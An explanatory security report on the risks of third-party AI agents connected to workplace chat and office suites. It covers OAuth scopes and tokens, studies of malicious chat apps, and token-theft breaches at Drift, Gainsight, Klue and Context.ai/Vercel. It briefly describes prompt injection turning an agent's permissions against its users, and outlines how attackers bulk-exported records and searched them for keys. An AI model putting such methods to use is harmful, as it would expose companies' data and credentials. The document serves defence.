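# Security risks of third-party AI agents in workplace chat and office suites

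## What workplace agents are and what they can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files or posting messages. Companies connect agents to their collaboration platforms, the chat services and office suites (Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365) where they keep their messages, mail, calendars and files. A third-party agent is run by a company other than the customer or the platform's owner.

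In February 2026, Slack opened two new interfaces for agents to all its customers and listed eighteen examples in its announcement (Slack, 2026). Cursor turns a channel discussion into a proposed code change. Wordsmith answers questions about company policy and drafts contracts. WRITER searches messages and files, reads whole threads and posts messages. Such agents tend to be more useful the more they can read, but this access also creates most of the security problem. The vendor's computers gain standing access to a customer's internal conversations, and the agent acts on text that an outsider may have planted there, an attack known as prompt injection.

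### One request from start to finish

If an employee tags an agent in a Slack project channel and asks it to summarize last week's decisions, most of the work happens outside Slack.

1. Slack sends a notification to the vendor's server. Its contents, as Slack's *app_mention event* sets them out, include the full text of the message, the time, and identifiers for the user, the channel and the workspace.
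2. The server acknowledges receipt and gathers context. It calls Slack's search interface and presents a token, a string of characters that stands for the permissions the customer has granted.
3. The server sends the question and the messages it found to a language model. Often another company runs the model, and that company is then a subprocessor: a firm to which the vendor passes customer data for processing.
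4. The model returns either a finished answer or a proposed action, for instance a request to post a certain text in a certain thread.
5. The server performs the action by calling Slack again with a token. Slack checks the token and posts the reply.

Slack's *The Events API* describes the same loop for ordinary apps, where fixed program logic decides how to respond to each event. In an agent, the language model makes that decision. The model doesn't need to hold any credentials, because the vendor's server holds them and makes the API calls.

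The second step can pull in a lot of data. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes a user asking where a conversation with "Jason" about reporting left off. The agent first searches the staff directory and finds two Jasons, along with their job titles, time zones and email addresses. Once the user has picked one, the agent searches the previous day's messages across public channels, private channels and direct messages, then fetches the entire thread. The vendor's server now has the thread and the contact details of both Jasons, including the one who wasn't involved.

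Slack narrows the search when the question is asked in a channel, because everyone there can read the answer. A search from a public channel returns only public material, even if the user has granted access to private channels. A search from a private channel returns material from that channel and from public channels in the same workspace. A search from a channel shared with another company returns material from that channel only.

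These checks apply to what leaves Slack, not to the code on the vendor's server. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out in *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* that the developer of a Slack or Teams app registers a list of permissions and a server address but submits no code, and so can change the app's behaviour at any time.

### Consent, scopes and tokens

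The vendor gets its token through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator give an app access to an account without sharing the password. The app sends the person to a consent page on the platform. The page lists the scopes the app wants, which are named permissions such as reading mail. If the person approves, the platform issues the token, and the app presents it with every later request. The platform generally grants access to whoever presents the token, so a thief who copies it can often use it as the vendor would.

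The usual protection is to make the access token short-lived and give the app a second credential, the refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Slack calls this token rotation and leaves it to the developer. Slack's *Using token rotation* says that access tokens never expire unless the app uses rotation. With rotation, they last twelve hours, and Slack revokes each refresh token after use. This limits the damage from an access token exposed in a log file, but helps much less against an intruder who controls the server where the vendor keeps the refresh tokens.

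Scopes vary enormously in what they open, and small differences in the name matter:

- Slack's *channels:history scope* lets an app view messages and other content in public channels to which someone has added it.
- Slack's *search:read.private scope* lets an AI app query messages and files in private channels. Each user must consent first, and can withdraw consent later.
- In Microsoft 365, as Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, explain, `User.Read` opens the profile of the signed-in user, while `User.Read.All` opens the profile of every user in the tenant, the organisation's separate area within the service.
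- In Google Drive, `drive.file` covers the files that a user opens with the app or that the app created. The scope named simply `drive` covers all the files the user can reach.

Microsoft also separates permissions by whose authority the app uses. With a delegated permission, the app acts for a signed-in user and can reach no more than that user can. An application permission works without a signed-in user and may cover every mailbox or file in the tenant, so it typically needs an administrator's consent. A third kind, resource-specific consent, limits an app to a particular team or chat, which would usually be enough for an agent that only answers questions in one project team.

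An app's scope is the first of two checks on what it can reach. Chen and colleagues describe the second, which the platform makes at each request. To read a private Slack channel, for example, an app needs the scope for private channels, and a member must have added it to that channel. Administrators who look only at the scope list may therefore overestimate an app's reach on the first day and underestimate it a year later, after colleagues have added it to forty channels.

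Vendors often have an ordinary reason for the permissions they request. Atlassian's *Slack apps scopes reference* shows that its Jira app, which tracks tasks, uses `channels:history` partly to suggest assignees for a task based on who took part in the thread. A customer that wants to grant less can remove scopes from a custom version of the integration, at the risk of losing features. It's hard to tell from a consent page that such a small convenience comes with the right to read channel history.

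### Acting as a bot and acting as a user

Slack issues two main kinds of token to an app. A bot token represents the app itself, and a user token represents a particular employee. Slack's *Tokens* states that a user token gives the app the same access to the workspace as that employee, within the scopes granted.

*Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) notes that an app with the `chat:write` scope posts under its own name if it uses a bot token, but under the name of the person who authorised it if it uses a user token. A bot receives events from the channels people have added it to, whereas a user token gives access to conversations the bot never joined. Ussery, an engineer at Slack, recommends bot tokens for most features, partly because they keep working after the employee who installed the app has left. This is convenient for operations, but it also means that an employee's departure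 won't switch the agent off.

Some products combine user and bot access. Composio supplies agent developers with ready-made connections to other services. According to Composio's *Slackbot*, its Slack connection reads the workspace, including direct messages, on behalf of the user who installed it, but posts as the bot. It can therefore search whatever that user can see, though colleagues in a channel may reasonably assume it has only a bot's access.

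### Who holds the tokens

A platform's own assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, needs no outside vendor's token because the company that runs the assistant already stores the data. This avoids the risk of theft from a separate agent vendor, but prompt injection remains a danger.

The vendor of a third-party agent holds the tokens for all its customers. Slack issues one bot token per app per workspace, according to the software company DevRev, so a vendor with a thousand customer workspaces keeps at least a thousand bot tokens, plus a user token for every employee who has granted one. The vendor may also leave the tokens with a supplier such as Composio, which offers to manage the OAuth connection itself, so a customer may never have heard of the company holding the tokens that give access to its chat history.

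A self-hosted agent runs on servers that the customer controls, and the customer keeps the tokens, so a thief cannot steal them from the agent's vendor. The agent may still send messages to an outside model provider, and the customer is responsible for patching the software and protecting the credentials. Companies also build their own assistants. The travel company Trivago told Slack that it had tested Slack's new interface with an internal assistant called Trivago Copilot.

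The last kind is the personal agent, which an employee connects to a work account, perhaps from a ChatGPT or Perplexity subscription or from a program on a laptop. In VentureBeat's *Slack is giving AI unprecedented access to your workplace conversations*, a Slack executive explains that when an agent acts on a user's behalf, the user authenticates to the agent, and the agent authenticates to Slack with the user's credentials. The agent can then reach only what that employee can reach, which is a great deal if the employee is a finance director or a system administrator. The access token is stored by the agent's vendor or on the employee's machine, and the employer may have no contract with the vendor and may not know that the connection exists.

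Many of these connections now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. A service publishes a list of operations in a form that a language model can use, and any compatible agent can call them without custom code for that service. Slack's MCP server, for example, lets agents search, read threads, send messages and create documents. MCP does not settle who should have access, and the agent still needs a token that someone has to keep safe.

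### Two studies from 2022

Academic researchers studied this model in ordinary chat apps before language-model agents arrived. Today's agents rely on the same kinds of scopes, tokens and events.

Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison could not inspect the apps' code, so they studied what one app can do to users and to other apps. They built malicious test apps, ran them in private workspaces where they were the only members, and assumed that a victim had already installed the app and approved its permissions. In 2021, they also collected the published permissions of 2,460 Slack apps and 1,304 Teams apps to estimate how many could carry out or suffer each attack.

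In the attack most relevant to agents, an app with permission to write as a user sends commands to another app's bot, which treats them as the user's own. The researchers used a test app to make a code-hosting app in Teams merge a code change, and the test app supplied the confirmation itself when prompted. They counted 563 Slack apps (23%) with a permission that would allow such an attack and, in the worst case, 1,493 (61%) that might be open to it. In Teams, 427 apps (33%) accepted the vulnerable type of command. Uninstalling the malicious app did not fully remove the risk, because in Teams it kept its permission to act for the user.

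A second attack took over slash commands, the typed shortcuts that start an app. When two Slack apps claimed the same command, Slack ran the more recently installed one. In the directory, 270 apps shared a command with another app. A third attack read private Slack messages without permission. Of the 1,640 apps that lacked that permission, only 11 had the other permissions the attack needed. All these counts are of apps that could be used in an attack, and the researchers did not accuse any listed app of carrying one out.

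*Hazard Integrated*, by Zha, Wang and colleagues, is a broader study that covers twelve team chat platforms. The team set four common-sense rules, among them that an app should not gain privileges beyond those of the person who installed it, and looked for violations. A manual review of how apps are installed, updated and configured found 25 issues. For the programming interfaces, the team built a tool that read the platforms' documentation, worked out how the calls depend on one another, and tried each call on behalf of someone who should not have been able to make it. The documentation covered 1,721 functions. The team analysed 712 of them, called 536 successfully, flagged 63 and confirmed 30 as risky by hand. This brought the total to 55 issues, eight of which vendors had acknowledged by the time of publication. On five of the twelve platforms, an app could ask for harmless permissions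 at installation and later acquire more sensitive ones through an unnoticed update.

The platforms' replies were inconsistent. Slack and Microsoft confirmed to Chen and colleagues that the attacks worked, but said they did not meet the companies' definitions of a vulnerability, because a workspace is a trusted environment and administrators will manage installations correctly. Slack acknowledged the slash-command problem to Zha and colleagues and paid them a bounty. It rejected their finding that an app could collect links from private channels, again saying that members are trusted. Zha and colleagues answered that Slack protects private channels from those same members, so it cannot trust them entirely. Their objection looks stronger now than it did in 2022, because a planted message may be enough to make a legitimate agent use its permissions to harm its users, even if no member is malicious.

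Slack has since tightened its controls on what AI apps can read. In February 2026 it announced that its search method for these apps had moved from a single `search:read` scope to separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages, with user consent required for all but public channels (Slack, 2026). Chen and colleagues had proposed finer scopes as one remedy. Slack also restricts the search interface to apps in its official directory and apps that a company builds for itself, and a bot can search only with a token from a message or mention that a user has just sent it. Chen and colleagues also wanted the platforms to split the permission to write, so that an app could message people without being able to command other apps. In Ussery's account from May 2026, however, `chat:write` still varies only by whether the app posts as itself or as a user.

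Microsoft's platforms also have a consent problem, though it takes a different form. Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace in September 2025, but across all their sources they could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps. When they installed the same Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and the marketplace, only Teams showed any information about permissions. Many of the apps they could examine asked for broad access across the tenant.

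### How many companies have connected agents

Good counts of workplace agents are scarce. Slack reported in February 2026 that more than 50 partners, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were building on its new interfaces. It also reported that search queries and MCP tool calls had each risen 25-fold since a limited release in October 2025, but it gave no starting figures, so the growth may have been from a small base.

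Two 2026 surveys measure the use of AI agents, but neither separates agents with access to a company's chat or mail from those that only write code or answer customers. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey from August (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI, and classes 16% of them as advanced users, who use agents for multi-step work.

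Official deployments are only part of the total. Half of workers use unapproved tools every month, according to *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026). Many of those tools will have no connection to a work account. The connected ones are the hardest for an employer to count, because an employee can often connect a tool with a single click on a consent page.

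## Drift: why the agent's vendor is worth attacking

A connection that the employer has approved can also go wrong, as Drift's customers found in August 2025. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find sales leads. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns it. Drift connects to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests. It could also connect to Slack and Google Workspace. A July 2025 guide listed 58 outside tools in all, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*.

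### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The attackers started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the sequence that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reconstructed. Between March and June 2025, the attackers downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that run on GitHub). They also explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

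Salesloft's notices don't explain how the attackers got into GitHub or how they moved from there to AWS. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets and copied some that were stored as environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Developers often keep cloud credentials in these settings, so the copied secrets may have given the attackers access to AWS.

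From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the stolen tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported for Google. They counted the records of each type and then exported them in bulk. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of its own case, with times in UTC:

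- On 12 August at 22:14, the attackers logged in with a stolen credential and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's account.
- Over the next two days, they studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases, counted its accounts, contacts and users, and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests.
- On 16 August, after nearly 48 hours without activity, they counted the support cases.
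- On 17 August at 11:11, they logged in from a new address and started a bulk export. It took just over three minutes to copy the text of the cases. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

The attackers moved faster at one US company, where they logged in, ran their queries, started a bulk job and sent a deletion request, all within a minute (Foulger, 2026, *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*).

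On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's public notice that day asked administrators to reconnect Drift but did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. On 23 August, six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim.

Salesloft initially told customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues updated their advisory to report that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took the product offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

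Nobody has firmly established who the attackers were. A Telegram channel whose name combined the names of several criminal groups claimed responsibility, but Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence linked the theft to any known group. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) places the theft among campaigns whose methods resemble those of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion.

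### What the attackers reached

The largest known data losses were from Salesforce, and they varied by customer. Cloudflare lost contact details and the text of support cases, but not their attachments. The security company Zscaler lost its customers' names, business email addresses, phone numbers and licensing details, along with text from some support cases.

The damage in Google Workspace appears to have been much smaller. On 9 August, an attacker used the Drift Email tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of accounts. The attacker could access only accounts that had been connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisation.

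Less is known about the effect on Slack. The attackers stole valid Slack tokens, along with tokens for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and for OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security. Salesforce, which owns Slack, disconnected Drift from it in late August. Salesloft described this as a precaution. Neither Google's advisory nor Salesloft's notices report that anyone read Slack messages with a stolen token.

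The best-known figure for the scale of the breach is Google's. Larsen put it at "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. This counts organisations whose data the attackers may have reached, not confirmed thefts. Google gave the figure on 26 August, when the known damage was limited to Salesforce, and kept it two days later, although more services were by then known to be involved. Salesforce spoke of only a "small number of customers".

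Nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had said publicly that the campaign affected them by the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. The article includes Okta, which sells login software, among the more than 700 targets, although the stolen token failed there.

### Why a stolen token works

The platform checks an administrator's password and second factor, such as a code from a phone, only when the administrator approves the app. Later requests need only the token, so the attackers could enter a company's Salesforce account without any employee's password or phone. Drift's tokens also worked from the attackers' servers. Binding each token to one client would have made it useless on another machine.

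The theft was also hard to notice. Security teams usually watch for suspicious sign-ins, such as a run of wrong passwords or an employee who appears in two countries at once. Here, an approved app seemed to be querying Salesforce, as Drift's customers had set it up to do. Microsoft reports that the activity often looked the same as legitimate integration traffic and did not produce the usual sign-in anomalies.

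Even so, a customer could have checked where the traffic came from. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses. The attackers connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept requests only from approved addresses, which blocked use of the stolen token, as Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains.

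Few companies had taken this step. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that companies have to configure the addresses by hand with help from every vendor, which can take days or weeks. Many online services don't offer the setting.

### Keys in the support tickets

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, though customer records can also be useful for fraud or extortion. After copying the records, the attackers searched them for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyse data.

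Such secrets can end up in business records when a customer who can't get a product to work pastes a log, a configuration file or a key into a support ticket. Cloudflare does not ask its customers for credentials, but when its staff searched the stolen text they found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs use the company's services. The company replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) reports that a Google Cloud spokesperson also confirmed that the stolen data contained victims' secrets.

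A key is often more useful to attackers than the rest of the ticket that contains it, because it may give them access to a live cloud system. The key may also belong to a different company from the one whose records they copied. The breach at Salesloft exposed Cloudflare's support tickets, which contained credentials belonging to Cloudflare's customers. Keys are also easy to find, because many have a recognisable format that free scanning software can detect in large amounts of text.

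The attackers may already have been following such a chain when they reached Cloudflare. On 9 August, three days before they entered its Salesforce account, they tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare could not determine where they had found it, but thinks it may have come from another Drift customer.

It's less clear how much the attackers gained from this search. In late August, Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in any of its current investigations. But this was only days after the theft, and someone could have used a key later if its owner had not replaced it.

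### The argument from concentrated tokens

The argument for considering agent vendors high-value targets is that one vendor holds many customers' tokens, the tokens have broad scopes and last a long time, and the records they give access to contain further secrets.

There is strong evidence that risk was concentrated at the vendor. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. After months of work on one company, they could try hundreds of others with little extra effort. Bradbury suspected that a single script had run against all the targets, because the attackers gave up on Okta after their attempts failed. But they spent days studying Cloudflare's account, so they may have given some victims more attention than others.

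Customers had few ways to see this risk from outside. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Drift had passed his company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others.

The breadth of the scopes is harder to judge. Harika (2025), in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack*, argues that Drift's access to Salesforce went far beyond what a chatbot needs, but does not list the scopes. Cloudflare's case supports this argument, because the company used Drift to let website visitors contact it, yet the stolen credential was enough to export the text of its support cases. The Google Workspace connection was narrower and exposed only the mailboxes linked to Drift. An attacker's reach therefore depended partly on how each service and customer had set up the connection.

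Tokens can keep working after a customer stops using the product they were issued for. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to security and planned to retire its token at the end of August, but the attackers used it before then. The security company SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer but was still breached, which Trend Micro takes as a sign that nobody had properly deactivated SpyCloud's token.

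An incident at Gainsight in November 2025 involved much older tokens. Gainsight makes software that tracks how a company's customers use its products, and also offers a Slack bot. On 19 November, Salesforce noticed requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's network, and revoked all the active ones. The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, which dated from October 2017 to August 2023, according to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*. The attackers had tested about 250 of them on 22 October, and used those that still worked from 16 to 19 November.

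Investigators traced the Drift tokens to a break-in at the vendor, but they never found the source of the Gainsight tokens. Gainsight's logs covered only one year, and every token was at least two years old. A member of ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*. The tokens' age makes it doubtful that they came from that break-in. Only about 23% of them still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November, and an intruder who copied the company's current tokens in autumn 2025 would have obtained newer ones as well.

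FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, noted in an alert that the two campaigns share a software signature. This suggests that the same people or tools were involved, but doesn't show that one theft led to the other.

As with Drift, estimates of the damage at Gainsight differed widely. Google said the incident might have affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts, according to Oasis Security's *The Gainsight - Salesforce OAuth Incident*. In an early update, Gainsight wrote that it knew of "only a handful" of customers whose data the attackers had reached (*Supporting our customers and community*). Gainsight has since introduced tokens that renew every few hours and refresh tokens that work only once.

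How many further secrets an attacker finds depends on the kind of record. Support cases can contain many, such as the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's, but sales records may hold little beyond contacts and prices. Chat history is probably closer to support cases, because colleagues also send each other logs and credentials when something breaks.

### What an AI agent adds

None of these premises involves a language model, so they could apply to any vendor that connects to its customers' systems. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers had to deceive Drift's chatbot, or even talk to it. They needed the tokens that Drift stored, and a calendar tool that stored the same tokens would have been just as useful to them.

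A June 2026 breach at Klue, which sells information about companies' competitors, supports this objection. The attackers got in with an old credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and never switched off (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). They then added code that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Slack, Google Drive and other services (*Klue supply chain attack*). The security company Huntress, one of the victims, lost business contacts, price quotes and sales communications, but found no sign that the attackers had obtained its employees' or customers' credentials.

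The objection is right about how the tokens were stolen and used, but agents can still make the problem worse, mainly because they tend to need more access. The developer of a conventional integration knows which fields it will read and can often limit its permissions to those. An agent that answers open-ended questions may need almost any message or file, so its vendor has a reason to request search access to whole channels and drives. Many agents also work across several services at once. Harika expects this to amplify the risks seen at Drift, since customers will trust the agents' activity as they trusted Drift's and see as little of it.

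Agents are also likely to be harder to monitor. A program that copies new contacts every night makes much the same requests each time, so a sudden export of all support cases should stand out to anyone watching. An agent chooses its queries based on what people ask, so an unusual search might come from a thief or from an employee with an unusual question.

Vendors of AI agents also tend to hold credentials for language models, which have resale value. The tokens stolen from Drift included some for OpenAI. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by November 2026 hackers were stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models at someone else's expense.

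Agents differ most clearly from conventional integrations in their exposure to prompt injection, which can let an attacker use an agent's permissions without stealing its token. A conventional integration that receives a planted message will usually just store or forward it.

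## Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's consent

In April 2026, Vercel, a cloud company that hosts other companies' websites and applications, disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal systems and some of its customers' credentials through a connection to Context.ai, a small developer of AI agents. Unlike Drift's customers, Vercel had not decided to make the connection. One employee had made it alone.

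### From the consent page to customers' keys

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025, and anyone could sign up. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications through a service run by another company, which Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) does not name. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted what Context.ai calls "Allow All" permissions.

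Context.ai's statement covers the start of the breach, and Vercel (2026) describes the rest:

1. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS cloud environment. The intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of the Office Suite.
2. The intruder used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there.
3. The Workspace account gave the intruder access to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there to an internal Vercel environment.
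4. Inside Vercel's systems, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, many of which held credentials.

Neither company explains how the intruder got from a token to control of an account. A token normally gives access only to the data its scopes cover, and doesn't let its holder sign in as the user. The companies also don't explain how the intruder moved from Workspace into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists some possibilities, including credentials found in the employee's mail or files and a shared sign-on system. Access to mail alone can be enough to get into some services, because they email password resets and login links.

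At the time of the breach, customers had to mark each environment variable as "sensitive" to stop anyone from reading its value back. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company stored all variables encrypted. But its systems could decrypt the unmarked ones, so an intruder inside those systems could too. Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any sensitive values. On 20 April, it announced that new variables would be marked sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026).

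Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed keys and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, since a stolen database password still works after the project that used it is deleted.

Vercel has not said how many customers the breach affected. It first described them as a "limited subset", then found a few more affected accounts when it widened its search of the logs. It also checked the software packages it publishes, which many other developers build into their own products, and found no tampering. On 16 October 2026, almost six months after the disclosure, Vercel said its remediation was complete and closed the incident.

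### Two accounts of who was responsible

Context.ai wrote that Vercel's "internal OAuth configurations appear to have allowed" the employee to grant such broad permissions. Vercel's bulletin traces the incident to the compromise of a third-party tool and does not discuss Vercel's own consent settings. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* describes each company as placing at least some of the blame on the other. Vercel declined to answer CyberScoop's questions.

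"Allow All" meant that the employee had accepted all the permissions the app requested. Penligent's *Vercel Security Incident* (2026) reports that Context.ai later reworded its statement to make this clear. The phrase could suggest that the employee had opened the whole company's Workspace, but one employee's consent covers only what that employee can reach. Neither company lists the scopes, so their statements don't show how much of the employee's mail and files the token could access.

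Context.ai's remark is plausible, because Google Workspace lets employees approve third-party apps unless an administrator changes the setting. But the remark explains only why the employee was able to grant the permissions. Context.ai itself designed the app to request those permissions and later lost the tokens.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so its purchasing process gave nobody a reason to review the company, send it a security questionnaire or ask for an audit report. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap". An organisation that builds its list of vendors from contracts and invoices will miss a free tool that holds a token for an employee's mailbox. It is more likely to find such a tool in the list of apps with access to its Google data.

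The Hacker News quotes Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, as saying that agent platforms usually belong to young companies without mature security programmes.

### Disputed claims from outside

Context.ai has not explained how the intruder got into its cloud. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), the likely cause was an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from a computer. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such infections, found in its records that the Lumma infostealer had infected one Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The computer's browser history included searches for cheats in the game Roblox. The malware stole logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party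 AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February.

The timing fits, and the stolen logins would have been useful to an intruder, but this doesn't prove anyone used them to enter Context.ai's AWS environment. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) treats the link as unconfirmed. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but the statement of 19 April does not mention malware. Context.ai later updated the statement but still did not explain the initial access, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*.

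Hudson Rock also notes that the infected employee could manage environment variables on Vercel, but these belonged to Context.ai's own project, which ran on Vercel's platform. Managing them would not by itself have given access to Vercel's internal systems, and both companies say the attacker went through Google Workspace.

The identity of the attackers is even less certain. On 19 April, someone using the name ShinyHunters went on a criminal forum and offered to sell what they described as Vercel's source code, databases and access keys for $2 million. Hudson Rock attributed the breach to the ShinyHunters group. The group denied involvement and called the seller an impersonator, according to Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* (2026). Austin Larsen of Google also thought the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel has confirmed the theft of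 some environment variables but not the larger haul the seller advertised.

Rauch strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers' work, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Trend Micro notes that speed is open to interpretation, since ordinary scripts can also be fast.

### What a breach notice should require

Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the AWS environment and the consumer product. On 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel, it reported that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Context.ai gives no exact date in March, so this report came between 19 days and seven weeks after it stopped the intrusion.

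Closing the environment could not cancel tokens the intruder had already copied. Those tokens could still work until someone revoked the grant or disabled the app at Google. Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention revoking users' tokens in March.

There may have been an earlier sign of trouble at Vercel too. One Vercel customer said OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked key, which they said had existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this report comes from a single person and does not prove that Vercel knew about the breach nine days before disclosing it.

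Many notice rules start the clock when a company becomes aware of a breach of personal data. Trend Micro gives the example of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows 72 hours from that point. A contract that copied this rule might not have helped in March, because Context.ai maintains that it did not yet know about the tokens. A customer that connects an agent to its mail or chat should therefore ask for more specific terms:

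- The vendor gives notice when it finds unauthorised access to any system that stores customers' tokens, even if it has no evidence that anyone copied them. A deadline of 24 or 48 hours from that discovery would be reasonable.
- It revokes the tokens at the same time, without waiting for the investigation to finish. Customers then have to reconnect the agent, which is a small cost by comparison.
- The notice identifies the app, the affected accounts, the scopes and the period of exposure. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app on 19 April so that other organisations could search for it.
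- The vendor sends updates as its findings change, and passes on notices from its own suppliers.
- These duties continue after the vendor retires the product or the customer leaves, for as long as any token still works.

Such a clause binds only a vendor that has signed it, so it would not have protected Vercel. Even without one, if many users of a consumer product sign up with email addresses at the same company, the vendor can warn that company's security team as well as the individuals. But for tools that employees connect without approval, an organisation's main protection is its own consent settings.

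### Settings that could have stopped the grant

Google lets a Workspace administrator decide what happens when an employee tries to connect an "unconfigured" app, meaning one for which the administrator has not set a policy. There are three options:

| Setting | What employees can connect |
|---|---|
| Allow any third-party app (the default) | Any app, which can ask for all data that the administrator has not restricted |
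| Allow sign-in only | Apps that ask for nothing beyond name, email address and profile picture |
| Allow no third-party apps | Only apps that the administrator has configured |

Either of the stricter settings would have stopped an unconfigured app from getting broad access to the employee's Google data. Agarwal (2026) also argues in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that blocking unconfigured apps would have prevented the grant.

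Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Gmail or Drive, to apps they have approved. Google then revokes the tokens of unapproved apps, which ends any access they were granted earlier. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, Google keeps a list of high-risk scopes, including those for reading a user's mail, files or chat messages. An administrator can block these while still letting employees share individual files with an app.

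An administrator can limit what an allowlisted app can access. Suppose a marketing team wants an agent to help with presentations. The administrator can choose Google's "Specific Google data" access level for the marketing department alone and permit only the sign-in scopes and `drive.file`, which is limited to files used with the app. A thief who stole one of the agent's tokens would then get some presentations, but no mail or other files. If the administrator instead marks the app as "Trusted", it can request access to all Google data, and a stolen token could do as much damage as one from an unapproved app.

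Google also has a verification programme for apps that access sensitive data. Verification shows that an app passed Google's security and privacy checks, but it can't guarantee that the vendor will keep its tokens safe afterwards.

Microsoft 365 handles consent through its identity service, Microsoft Entra. Entra's user-consent policy determines whether employees can approve an app themselves and which permissions they can grant. An administrator has to approve anything beyond that. Slack's equivalent is app approval, which requires members to ask before they install an app in a workspace. These settings can vary by tenant or workspace, so administrators should check each one they manage.

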